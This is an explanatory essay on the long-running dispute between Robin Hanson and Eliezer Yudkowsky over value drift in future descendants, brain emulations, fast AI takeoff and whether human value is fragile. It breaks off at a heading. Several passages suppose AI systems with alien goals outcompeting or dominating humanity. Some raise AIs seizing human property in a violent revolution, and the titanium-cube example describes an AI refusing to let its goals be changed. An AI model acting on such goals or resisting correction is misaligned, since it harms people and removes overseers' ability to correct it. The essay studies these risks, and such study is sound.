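# Robin Hanson's acceptance of changing values in our descendants, and the dispute over whether value is fragile

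## The two writers and the ideas they start from

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued on and off since 2008 about a distant future whose inhabitants care about nothing that people care about now. Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of artificial intelligence, expects such a future to contain almost nothing worth having, and thinks people alive today should try to prevent it. Hanson, an economist, points out that values have always changed from one generation to the next. He expects them to change a great deal further, and thinks we should mostly let them.

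Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. According to his staff biography there, *Robin D. Hanson*, he has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he forecasts a society of brain emulations.

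Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where he worked on what he called Friendly AI, AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it becomes more capable. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction.

Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting one's own errors of judgement. According to its *About* page, the blog began in November 2006 and the two wrote most of the posts, though a few dozen people contributed. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky left to found a sister site, Less Wrong, where he put his old posts, and Hanson later made Overcoming Bias his personal blog. Because they were writing for a blog, their texts are mostly short posts and quick replies in comment threads, and they assumed that readers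 had followed along for months. In *Value is Fragile*, the essay at the centre of the dispute, Yudkowsky (2009) told readers that the full defence of his claim ran through three quarters of everything he had posted.

### The basic terms

*Value drift* is change over generations in what people, or their successors, ultimately care about, whatever its cause. For example, a family might have farmed one valley for two centuries. The great-grandfather would have gone hungry rather than sell the land, because he valued keeping it in the family for its own sake. His great-granddaughter sells it without regret and spends the money on travel. She does so because she cares about different things than he did, not because she is mistaken about any fact.

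The definition includes the word "ultimately" because many apparent changes in values are only changes in method. If the old man rode to market and she drives, that difference alone is not a change in values. Philosophers call what a person wants for its own sake a *terminal value*, and what a person wants only as a means to something else an *instrumental value*. Most people who buy a bus ticket to visit a friend value the ticket instrumentally and the friend's company terminally. An instrumental value can also become terminal. A miser who began by saving against a bad harvest may come to love money for its own sake without ever having decided to.

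Hanson uses *descendants* for all later minds that inherit from us by genes, culture or design, including grandchildren and AIs that people have built and trained on human writing. In an interview on Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he recommends thinking of AIs in this way instead of as humanity's greatest threat. Most people forgive their grandchildren a fair amount of strangeness, and anyone who accepts the word for AIs is more inclined to forgive them as much. Yudkowsky would object here because he cares about whether the values themselves pass down, and people can make a machine that inherits none of theirs.

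An *em* is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. A laptop can play a 1980s console game by running software that imitates the console's chips, and an em would imitate a brain in the same way. The em of a plumber would remember her childhood and know her trade, but it could also copy itself, keep backups and run at different speeds. Ems matter here as an intermediate case, because they would start out with human values but live in conditions no human has ever lived in.

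*AI alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right things. A manager who pays call-centre staff by the number of calls they close has a similar problem on a small scale. He will get short calls and angry customers, because he rewarded something close to what he wanted rather than the thing itself. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, define alignment as ensuring that AI systems "are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values". The word "appropriate" leaves open the important question of whose values count.

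The standard example of a worthless goal is that of the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. A person who orders stationery for an office stops when the drawer is full, because she also wants desk space and a balanced budget. If she wanted only paperclips, she would have no reason to stop. Given enough power, the AI would turn the whole world into paperclips, including people, without bearing them any ill will.

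A *singleton* is a single agent or government that controls the whole world and has no competitors. If one landlord owns all the housing in a town and dislikes dogs, no tenant can keep one, but if there are fifty landlords, one of them will accept a dog to get the rent. *Foom* is a very fast rise of one AI system from modest ability to overwhelming power. It is like a workshop that uses its tools to make better tools, and those to make better ones still, so quickly that it can suddenly undersell every other firm on earth.

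### The 2008 debate about foom

In November 2008, Hanson described to his readers an imaginary company called UberTool, which was much like that workshop, and asked why anyone should believe in it. The exchange that followed fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which an AI past a certain level would redesign itself and use each gain to make the next, until one system outclassed everybody else. Hanson expected many competitors, because useful tools usually need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community and spread from one team to another. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 and meant to use better tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing any competitors. Yudkowsky thought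 the origin of life and the arrival of human minds were closer precedents. Hanson took him to be predicting growth of some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, and Yudkowsky answered that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well. Neither changed the other's mind much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still gave foom some probability but thought many people overrated it.

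The outcome of that argument affects what is at stake in the dispute over values. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI whose values shift haphazardly as it rewrites itself, then freeze for good once it can do so without error. Whatever it wants at that point determines the future of the universe. With many competitors, values never freeze this way. They keep changing, those that help their holders survive and multiply spread, and a bad set may later give way to another. This makes it easier to be calm about any particular change, but the calm may not be warranted, since competition could still wear away everything people now care about, only more slowly. Halting value drift among many competitors would also require somebody to have power over all the rest, which would make them something close to a singleton.

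Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed values directly on 9 December 2008, in a comment thread they later reprinted. Hanson had written that beliefs and values should keep changing as each age adds to what it inherits. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson didn't seem very upset about this, and asked him to name a change he would regard as a disaster. Yudkowsky argued that if hardly anyone in the future shares your aims, then on the face of it the future holds very little that you would count as good. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, he gave ems who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

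An em that is untroubled by losing one copy of itself may still love its friends and enjoy its work, so this mild example supports the view that a single value can shift without catastrophe. But Yudkowsky had asked about a future in which almost nobody holds the values in question, and Hanson says almost nothing about that in his reply.

### Three questions that are often run together

Part of the trouble in that exchange is that Yudkowsky asked whether a change would be bad, and Hanson began by answering that it would happen. Whether anyone could or should stop the change is a third question. Devout parents, for example, may expect their small child to give up the faith as an adult and think this would be a grave loss, yet still think it wrong, or beyond their power, to prevent it by keeping the child away from the world. They could hold any one of these views without holding the others.

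Whether values will change is a question of fact, and the evidence comes from history, biology, economics and the study of how training shapes AI systems. Both writers expect values to change unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it, but they disagree about which changes are large. Hanson (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, where he suspected that they treat value change among non-AI descendants as minor, perhaps because they see culture as minor next to DNA. He thinks human culture makes people quite pliable, and he sees much less difference between people and AIs in this respect than his opponents do.

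A forecast alone can't settle whether the change would be bad, because that judgment needs a standard. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that any standard we use to call a change an improvement is itself one of our values and doesn't exist outside human brains. He does not want the future to resemble the present, and says he would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, so long as their values descend in detail from human ones. In this dispute, "alien" can therefore mean either a way of life we would find bewildering or a set of ends that includes none of ours. Readers who miss the difference tend to mistake Yudkowsky for a plain conservative.

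Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether anyone could or should stop values from changing. In December 2008 Hanson told Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build a world-controlling AI, however loving its purposes, as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that the builders must not write their own opinions into such a machine. It should work from what the whole human species would want on reflection, which he likened to sharing out a pie when one could have seized it. Hanson was less opposed than his language suggested. In a later thread in their collection, he said he would take unlimited power himself if he thought he would use it better than whoever was about to grab it, and that he approved of Yudkowsky's working on plans for that case. He objected that the case was unlikely and drew attention away from other cases. A good part of their disagreement on this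 question in 2008 was therefore about how likely that case was.

### Timeline

- **2009.** On 29 January Yudkowsky publishes *Value is Fragile*. Hanson replies in the comments that he has considered all the posts behind it and still disagrees. In early March, by the EA Forum's dating, Yudkowsky founds Less Wrong.
- **2016.** Oxford University Press publishes Hanson's *The Age of Em* in June.
- **2023.** In the spring Hanson writes a run of posts on AI risk, among them "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", which invites readers to picture a future that has somehow kept out for ever any AI that might take control.
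- **2024.** Hanson turns much of his attention to cultural drift, his name for change in shared norms and status markers that selection no longer corrects.
- **2025.** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. Hanson spends a day reading it and objects on 17 September that its core arguments would condemn any changed descendants, human ones included.
- **2026.** In January readers of the EA Forum take up Hanson's review. In September Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, attacks utilitarians at AI companies, people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, and warns that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos filled with blissful AIs.

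## Why Hanson accepts that descendants will hold alien values

Hanson has made much the same argument in blog posts, magazine essays and interviews for well over a decade. It has five steps:

1. Human values have changed a great deal in the past.
2. Selection and changing circumstances caused most of the change. People seldom argued one another into new values.
3. Technology will go on changing people's circumstances, so values will go on changing too, with or without AI.
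4. AIs and ems will inherit much from us, so they are our descendants, not invaders.
5. To stop the change, some generation would need more power over its descendants than any generation has ever had.

All five are claims about how the world works, and someone could accept all of them and still be dismayed. Hanson's recommendation that we should mostly leave our descendants free also needs a moral premise.

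Hanson makes this argument most compactly in *AI is Acceleration*, a blog post that appears to date from February 2026. He argues that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future, which AI may only bring sooner. He says descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, won most conflicts with them, and adopted different values whether or not the ancestors approved. Ancestors still made great sacrifices for their descendants. Hanson expects AIs to continue the pattern, and says preventing it would take "unprecedented powers over descendants".

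### Foragers, farmers and industrial people

Hanson's main evidence that values changed greatly in the past is a history of three ways of life, which he tells at the start of *The Age of Em* and again in an interview with David Wright, *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*. Foragers lived in bands of about thirty and might meet 150 people in a lifetime. They shared food, let nobody dominate the group, had plenty of leisure, were fairly promiscuous and mostly did what felt right. Farming began ten or fifteen thousand years ago, and farmers came to accept rank, property, marriage, long hours and organised war. Foragers would have found much of this horrifying, and Hanson thinks that by many measures individual lives got worse. The new values spread because they suited farming, and communities that held them displaced those that didn't.

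Hanson thinks poverty made people follow social rules. Villagers could warn an unmarried young woman that if she had a child, both of them might starve, and could point to someone this had happened to. In *Fear Made Farmers*, an October 2010 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Past*, Hanson says farming required behaviour that was mostly unnatural to foragers, and suggests that greater self-control made it possible.

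Then industry made wealth grow faster than population, and the old threats became less effective. Outside work, people have drifted back towards forager attitudes. They want more leisure and art, have fewer children, and care less about religion, rank and war. But at work they tolerate more ranking and more orders than most farmers would have, because large organisations produce the wealth that way. Eugene Wei, in *Liberals versus conservatives?*, quotes a 2010 post in which Hanson says people live like farmers when poor and prefer to "buy a forager lifestyle when rich".

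In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson argues that ten thousand years gave people time to adapt substantially, but not fully, to farming, so some people and places remain more like foragers than others. He also thinks the differences between foragers and farmers match those between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes. This match is only modest support for his account, since many other theories also predict that rich countries will be more permissive.

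Hanson's account of industrial people is awkward for his argument. If people return to forager values once they are rich enough, then whatever makes those values feel natural survived thousands of years of farming and changed much less than culture did. The history is therefore better evidence that human values can change a lot than that they can change without limit, and an AI has no forager past to return to.

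It is also unclear how many of these changes were in terminal values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three conversations that Hanson recorded in 2023. In one of them, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, stays the same. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people don't know which of their own goals are fundamental, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse.

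In *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Hanson conceded part of Grace's point. He agreed that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, and that much of what they call their values is a way to show which faction they belong to or a symbol to rally around. He still thought that laws and mission statements showed real change. But if people can't tell their terminal values from their instrumental ones, we can't learn from history how far the terminal ones have moved, and that uncertainty weakens Hanson's first step as much as Grace's objection.

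### No generation chose its future

Hanson's case is stronger on the causes of change. He told Wright that nobody planned or voted on the large changes in history, which resulted from many local choices that people made for local reasons. In Lantz's account, he adds that argument is a fairly weak cause of new values, because most people go along as their world changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replies that this isn't true of him. He may be right about himself, but Hanson's claim is about most people and allows for a few who change their minds because of arguments.

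In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and the rise of agriculture is one of his past examples. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, uses the same example against the common worry that AI will make humanity "lose control of its future". He points out that ten thousand years ago, no one decided that farming should replace foraging, that states should grow more complex, that slavery should become common or that the divisions between men and women should harden. He argues that no generation really gets to choose what comes next so long as competition is strong or there is a lot of random drift. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence lasted.

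Garfinkel then asks what people might mean by losing something they never had, and offers three clearer versions of the worry. Individuals might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and lock some things in. He notes that missing this chance is a loss only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

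In the comments, a reader asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology. Garfinkel thought they would not, and later quoted Hanson's February 2018 post *On Value Drift*. Hanson wrote there that human culture can already express a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits, and that ems would inherit this flexibility and might add to it by altering their brains directly. He didn't see why people who worry about value drift should worry about AI in particular.

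Garfinkel quoted the post to disagree with it. He thinks human biology gives people at least a strong bias towards certain values, and that it is natural to worry about AI because an AI need not share that bias. He also doesn't think changed values drove most of history. In his view, technology and economic change came first, and without them the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Another commenter answered that India has had far more vegetarians than China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar, and Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last and matter.

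Garfinkel therefore supports Hanson's account of the past but doesn't share his calm. He says the results of AI could be much worse by our standards than the results of farming were by foragers' standards. Anyone who wants control over the future is asking for something earlier generations never had, but their lack of control doesn't make the next change harmless.

### Whether our ancestors would have approved

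Hanson often says that if people from 300, 3,000 or 30,000 years ago had seen us in detail, a great many would have been horrified and would have stopped us if they could. On this view, we exist because they couldn't see far enough ahead or act together.

Mowshowitz doubts that ancient people would have stayed horrified by modern values. In Lantz's paraphrase, he thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, welcome the longer lives and better houses, and come to endorse most of our attitudes on reflection, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson answers that we have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring their family lines. He adds that we talk back to our elders, indulge ourselves, put romance ahead of duty to family, and command and destroy nature on a scale many of them would have hated. Mowshowitz replies that much of the old behaviour was practical.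 People sacrificed to Apollo to get something in return, and would stop once they learned that it didn't work. Hanson responds that most people saw their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as mattering in themselves, not as means to something else.

Hanson and Mowshowitz are partly talking about different kinds of change. If a Greek gives up sacrifices because he learns they have no effect on the harvest, he has corrected a belief and his terminal values haven't changed. If he stops caring about his ancestors' honour after ten years among people who don't care about theirs, he may sincerely approve of what he has become, but he is judging by his new values. Most creatures that can adapt would approve of themselves in this second way. Mowshowitz's argument requires the Greek to approve for reasons he already had, and there is some reason to doubt that he always would. Most people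 who grow up Amish, for instance, choose to stay, though the Amish live alongside modern America and know it well.

In Lantz's account, Hanson also concedes that people might come to approve of most strange futures, given enough time, even though they recoil from a description of them. This weakens his claim about horrified ancestors as an objection to Mowshowitz, who was asking about the ancestors' considered view, not their first reaction.

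### What ems might come to value

*The Age of Em* is Hanson's nearest thing to a worked example of future value drift. Because ems (brain emulations) start out human, any strangeness in their society must come from their circumstances. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that once ems are cheap, they can do nearly any human job for less and will replace human workers. Factories could then make workers as well as machines. He told Wright that a factory today produces goods worth as much as itself within a few months, but that the economy takes about fifteen years to double, mainly because factories can't make people. With ems, it might double every few months. The population would grow faster than wealth, and wages would fall until they just covered an em's hardware and energy.

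Hanson thinks low wages make values easier to forecast, because poor creatures mostly do what they must to survive, while predicting what rich ones will do requires knowing what they want. He is therefore more confident about ems than about people fifty years from now, who will probably still be rich.

Copying makes the selection very fast. In an invented example, two ems, Ruth and Paul, start with a thousand copies each. Ruth doesn't mind making a copy that works for an afternoon and then ends. Paul minds a great deal, and pays for every copy of himself to have a long retirement. Because of this expense, his copies double every four months and Ruth's every three. After two years there are 64,000 Pauls and 256,000 Ruths, so the share of ems with Ruth's attitude to ending has risen from half to four fifths, though no em has changed its mind. Hanson expects the em era to last about two years.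 At the typical speed he estimates, a thousand times that of a human brain, an em would experience about two thousand years in that time.

Some of the values Hanson forecasts follow from copying. People today admire wealth per person and rarely care how many descendants somebody has. Ems would also admire the size of a clan, which is all the copies of one person. Schooling would count for less, since an employer could judge a worker by how her other copies had done. Wright found the casual ending of copies hard to believe, and Hanson replied that farming societies had raised people in large numbers and let many die in wars and famines. If, as Hanson says, poverty turned foragers into farmers, the poverty of ems should also push values back towards those of farmers and undo much of the drift of the last few centuries.

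Further ahead, Hanson expects a stranger change, in which creatures consciously want many descendants and plan for them. Humans want sex, affection and respect, and these desires used to lead to plenty of children without anyone planning it. In a world where those desires no longer fit, a creature that plans for descendants should in the long run have more of them than one that follows the old desires. He doesn't think this change has to happen while ems dominate. If it did, almost everyone would want descendants as a terminal value, and everything else ems care about would survive only where it was useful or took few resources to keep.

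### What AIs would inherit

For AIs that are not copies of humans, Hanson gives a different argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. He argues that people want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. This conclusion appeals to loyalty to one's lineage, which raises its own difficulties.

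In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that companies will design AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, because AIs have to fit into jobs and social roles that people shaped for people. He adds that companies and their customers suffer most of the harm when an AI behaves badly, which gives them reason to test for it. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson compares this to raising children, whom adults press to act as if they shared adult values until they mostly do.

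Summaries of Hanson can easily leave out this step, which makes him sound absurd. One comment on Grace's post about their conversation, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, parodies him as holding that we should be content for AIs to murder us within the decade because we can't preserve our values for ever. Another comment points out that he expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many of our features even when they have become very strange.

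It is uncertain how much of our values AIs will keep. In his 2018 post, Hanson accepted that AIs not based on ems could in principle hold any values at all, but he relied on their social roles to keep those values near ours in the shorter run. He tells Mowshowitz that AIs could carry on human choices, such as democracy over autocracy, and Mowshowitz answers that nobody knows how to make them do so. An AI product that acts as if it valued friendship is also weaker evidence that our values will last than a child who does, because the child has a nature like her parents' and we know roughly how such children turn out. Hanson's argument from inheritance is strongest for the AIs that companies sell and monitor now, and it weakens the further ahead he applies it.

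### The price of preventing change

Hanson doesn't dismiss the wish to stop change. In Quillette he writes that change has been good for us so far but that "maybe we just got lucky". He says that halting change, or setting up central powers strong enough to allow only the changes most people approve, is perhaps "a proposal worth considering", though he denies that AI is the root of the problem. He objects to the proposal because of its downsides.

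A world that froze its values would need something close to a singleton, since a country that froze its values alone would fall behind the rest. In Lantz's account, Hanson points out that humanity has little experience of global government, which carries enormous dangers. Freezing values would also slow growth, because people who fix things early, before they know what else depends on them, give up improvements they can't foresee. Hanson asks Grace to imagine that the engineers of 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like. He also blames past caution for the present state of nuclear power, and thinks we could otherwise have had ten times as much energy.

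Preventing change would require the greatest sacrifice once space travel is possible. A central government can restrain competition on one planet, and perhaps across one solar system, but messages to other stars take years and colonists there would soon be beyond its reach. A civilisation determined to stay as it is would therefore have to forbid them to leave. Hanson reached this view partly by thinking about UFOs. He had asked himself what could explain aliens who were here but had not filled the galaxy. His best explanation was that they had banned colonies for fear of what the colonists would become, and he gave this odds of about one in a thousand before looking at any sightings. He now worries that humans will do the same. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson would rather we fill the nearest million galaxies with very strange descendants than stay in the solar system and decay slowly.

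There may be more options than these two. Assadi lists three things that could in principle hold back competition: a world government, strong coordination among many states, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If defenders had that advantage, a community could keep its own values while others changed theirs, without anyone ruling the world. Grace suggests a delay to gain more say over which values come next. In Lantz's account, Hanson replies only that this seems unlikely to matter in the long run, which is a weaker argument than the one he makes against permanent control.

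In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson explains why the idea of control appeals to people. He thinks wealth and peace have made us more willing to indulge forager morality, and that foragers typically want norms and governance to protect shared human values from dangerous competition. He may be right about where the wish for control comes from, but its origin does not show whether the fear of competition is justified.

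### Prediction, permission and disappointment

Hanson sometimes predicts that our descendants will change and sometimes argues that we should let them. *AI is Acceleration* is nearly all forecast. He makes the moral claim most plainly in Quillette, under a subheading that says we "must free our artificial descendants" to choose what they become. His main argument there is that natural selection favours creatures who support their descendants, including very different ones. We can infer from this which attitudes will spread, but it is a reason to adopt them only for someone who already wants their lineage to last.

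Hanson's other reason is fairness. As Lantz reports it, Hanson thinks we should let descendants choose what they become because we want to choose what we become, and he compares them with grandchildren who inherit property and use it in ways their grandparents wouldn't have. This is an argument against binding descendants, but it doesn't imply that they will choose well, and Hanson doesn't claim that they will. When Wright called the modern distaste for conquest an achievement, Hanson said he was trying to stay neutral about what counts as an achievement. When Mowshowitz asks whether he is confident that people who would vote against the future are wrong, Hanson doesn't quite say that he is. In Lantz's version, he says that he wants to bet against them.

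Hanson's acceptance has limits. He expects descendants to keep the peace through norms and laws more than through shared values, and in Quillette he lists a violent revolution, in which AIs seize human property and most people die, among the outcomes to fear. Mowshowitz asks him how bad a future would have to be for him to wish nobody had built AI. Hanson's test, as Lantz gives it, is whether he would rather humanity had lived some number of years longer and then died out. He finds such judgements very hard to make, and thinks a universe of paperclips is a cartoonish scenario that no plausible competition would produce. But he would be quite disappointed by a future with no complexity, only the same thing everywhere, because the universe already looks that way to him and he hopes for something better.

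So Hanson does have a standard, though a much looser one than most people's. He had asked Grace where she would stop if she had to give up a favourite song, then hip hop, then music, and then anything that resembled music, and he complained that there was no principle for deciding. He himself seems to stop somewhere near complexity. But he described the descendants who might fill a billion light years to Wright as passionate and lively as well as complicated, and a universe could be extremely complicated without containing anyone passionate or lively.

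## Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky, like Hanson, would like the future to be full of passionate and lively strangers. Hanson expects such a future to come from leaving descendants free to change, but Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that it will come only from minds that have inherited human values in detail. He argues that any other minds would very probably produce something dull and pointless.

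Yudkowsky says the inheritance has to include "metamorals" as well as morals. A shopkeeper's belief that she shouldn't cheat customers is part of her morals. Her metamorals are the standards she would use to revise that belief, such as the idea that a rule should bind her as well as her competitors. Descendants who inherited both could reject many of our moral opinions and still satisfy Yudkowsky, provided they used standards that grew out of ours.

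Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A future can be worthless because the minds that shape it lack a single part of human value, even if they have all the rest.
2. People have these parts because of the particular way human brains evolved. A mind can be extremely capable without them.
3. A capable mind that lacks one of them has no reason to add it.
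4. The standard by which we call a future good exists only in human brains, so if minds that hold it disappear, nothing will pull the future back towards it.
5. Therefore, unless the minds that shape the future inherit human values reliably and in detail, the future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

### Three minds with something missing

Yudkowsky supports the first step with three thought experiments. In the first, a mind has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Someone might gladly relive the best day of her life ten times and still feel that the trillionth repeat added nothing. If she is right, a good future needs variety as well as good moments.

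The second mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Even its sense of constant novelty is false. Yudkowsky wants to show that people value more than their own feelings. A mother who gets cheerful letters from her son every week would be horrified to learn that a neighbour had forged them to keep her happy. She wanted her son to be well, and the letters comforted her only because she believed that he was.

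The third mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. He admitted in 2009 that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him. He and Soares later wrote, in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that predicting and steering the world probably don't require consciousness. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also in the supplement, they point to Stockfish, a program that beats the best human players at chess and is neither happy nor sad. Stockfish shows that a machine can have one narrow skill without feelings, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that can do everything people do.

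All three minds come very close to having human values, which is why Yudkowsky calls value fragile as well as complicated. A city is complicated, but it can lose a bridge and still work. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though he doesn't think this is true of every value. Critics dispute whether losing one value would leave nothing of value, and whether the point holds when many minds compete.

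### What counts as boring

Eleven days earlier, Yudkowsky had written an essay on the value that the first mind lacks. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He noted that boredom is more selective than a dislike of repetition. People get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time, but nobody wants to get bored with breathing, which is the same motion for decades. Yudkowsky proposed that boredom should not apply to very basic activities, such as breathing, or to very general ones, such as thinking or caring about other minds. He thought we should look for novelty in the activities between these, where there is still something to learn.

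Small differences in what bores a species could produce very different worlds. Aliens who counted a new shade of colour as a new experience might play what we would call the same game for ever. Aliens with a stricter standard than ours for what counts as new might look at one day in one person's life and see no reason to look at anybody else's.

In the first comment under that essay, Hanson (addressed as Robin in the replies) asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or just his own. He thought quite a few people were happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a promotion, they want the status and don't expect to learn anything. Another reader replied that these people's lives do vary from year to year, and that they would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable.

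The reply seems right about the extreme case, which is the only case the thought experiment relies on. But Hanson's comment raises a problem for the claim that the future must inherit human values in detail. Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that people's present boredom probably works differently. If people disagree this much about what counts as the same thing, it isn't clear whose version their descendants should inherit.

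### How means became ends

One might expect any successful mind to have boredom, since it is useful. Yudkowsky's answer starts from evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why people aren't obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness, roughly a creature's success in spreading its genes through its offspring and other relatives. Natural selection favours only what raises this fitness. Yet nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, and people who have it still use contraception and eat sweets.

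Yudkowsky traces the variety of human values to the limits of early brains. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. Early brains couldn't work that out, so animals evolved to enjoy the fruit itself. Over millions of years they acquired many rewards of this kind, for eating, building nests, helping siblings, winning allies and finding things out. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already enjoyed. A human engineer would then have replaced the old rewards with the single goal of reproduction, but natural selection can't redesign a brain that quickly. So selection for reproduction alone produced creatures whose goals had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", as Yudkowsky puts it, and who want many things for their own sake.

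One reader of *Value is Fragile* was more hopeful. He pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of 8,000 parts, and that anyone who lost the formula could work out an equally good one from the aim of winning at chess. He thought human values were similar details, which later minds could recreate if they needed them. Another reader replied by imagining a Deep Blue that enjoyed those 8,000 things whether or not it won. That machine would find losing them a horrible disaster and wouldn't care what its programmers had been aiming at. If Yudkowsky is right about evolution, people are like that machine, since parents don't love an adopted child less for lacking their genes.

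Yudkowsky also thought that if selection went on for another billion years, intelligent creatures might want only to outreproduce one another and treat everything else as a means to that. He was glad this hadn't happened to us. Hanson forecasts something close to it, descendants who consciously plan to have many descendants of their own, but it troubles him much less.

### Why a capable mind could do without boredom

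A mind that never tried anything new would miss a great deal, so any capable mind needs some way to explore. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't need to enjoy exploring or want novelty for its own sake. Computer scientists call the choice between trying something new and repeating the best thing found so far the *exploration–exploitation tradeoff*. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with a row of levers that give different rewards, where there is too little time to pull them all.

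Suppose, for illustration, that each lever always pays the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the best lever found so far pays 97. A machine has one pull now and a thousand after it. An untried lever pays 50 on average, so trying one loses an average of 47 on this pull. It has a 3 per cent chance of beating 97, by an average of 1.5 if it does, so the expected gain is 0.045 on each later pull, or 45 over the thousand. The expected loss is larger than the gain, so the machine should pull the old lever now and on every remaining turn. A person with the same pulls might well try other levers just for a change, and would earn less on average.

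A paperclip maximizer would at first devote many resources to searching for better ways to make paperclips. As the search turned up less, it would switch those resources to the best known method and use that from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of an AI that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy in its first million years trying every plausible recipe once, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. They don't expect any real AI to want this. The example shows that a mind can finish exploring, know that a human would find the rest of its existence boring, and have no reason to care.

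They make much the same argument about curiosity. People investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom because they feel curious, but a mind could instead estimate how useful the information is likely to be and investigate when the estimate was high enough. It could learn from experience that odd noises are often worth investigating and that discoloured soil seldom is. A commenter under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes a related point about deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. If a program can master its surroundings without exploring, it won't learn to explore.

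Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope, held by some people, that an AI with dull goals would see how dull they were and rewrite them. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that if it rewrote itself to want happiness, it would be happy and would never want to go back. But it could also predict that there would then be fewer cubes, so it wouldn't make the change. They ask the reader to imagine a pill that would make him care about titanium cubes above all else. After taking it he would beg to stay that way, but this gives him no reason to take it now.

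These arguments are strong evidence that a mind can be very capable without valuing novelty or discovery. They are weaker evidence about the AIs that people will build. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to want some useful things for their own sake, as humans did, though they expect any resulting drive to differ from human curiosity. Hanson expects AIs that learn from human writing and work in human jobs to inherit much more from humans. Examples about ideal optimizers can't settle this disagreement, which is about what training puts into a mind.

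### Why lost values would not return

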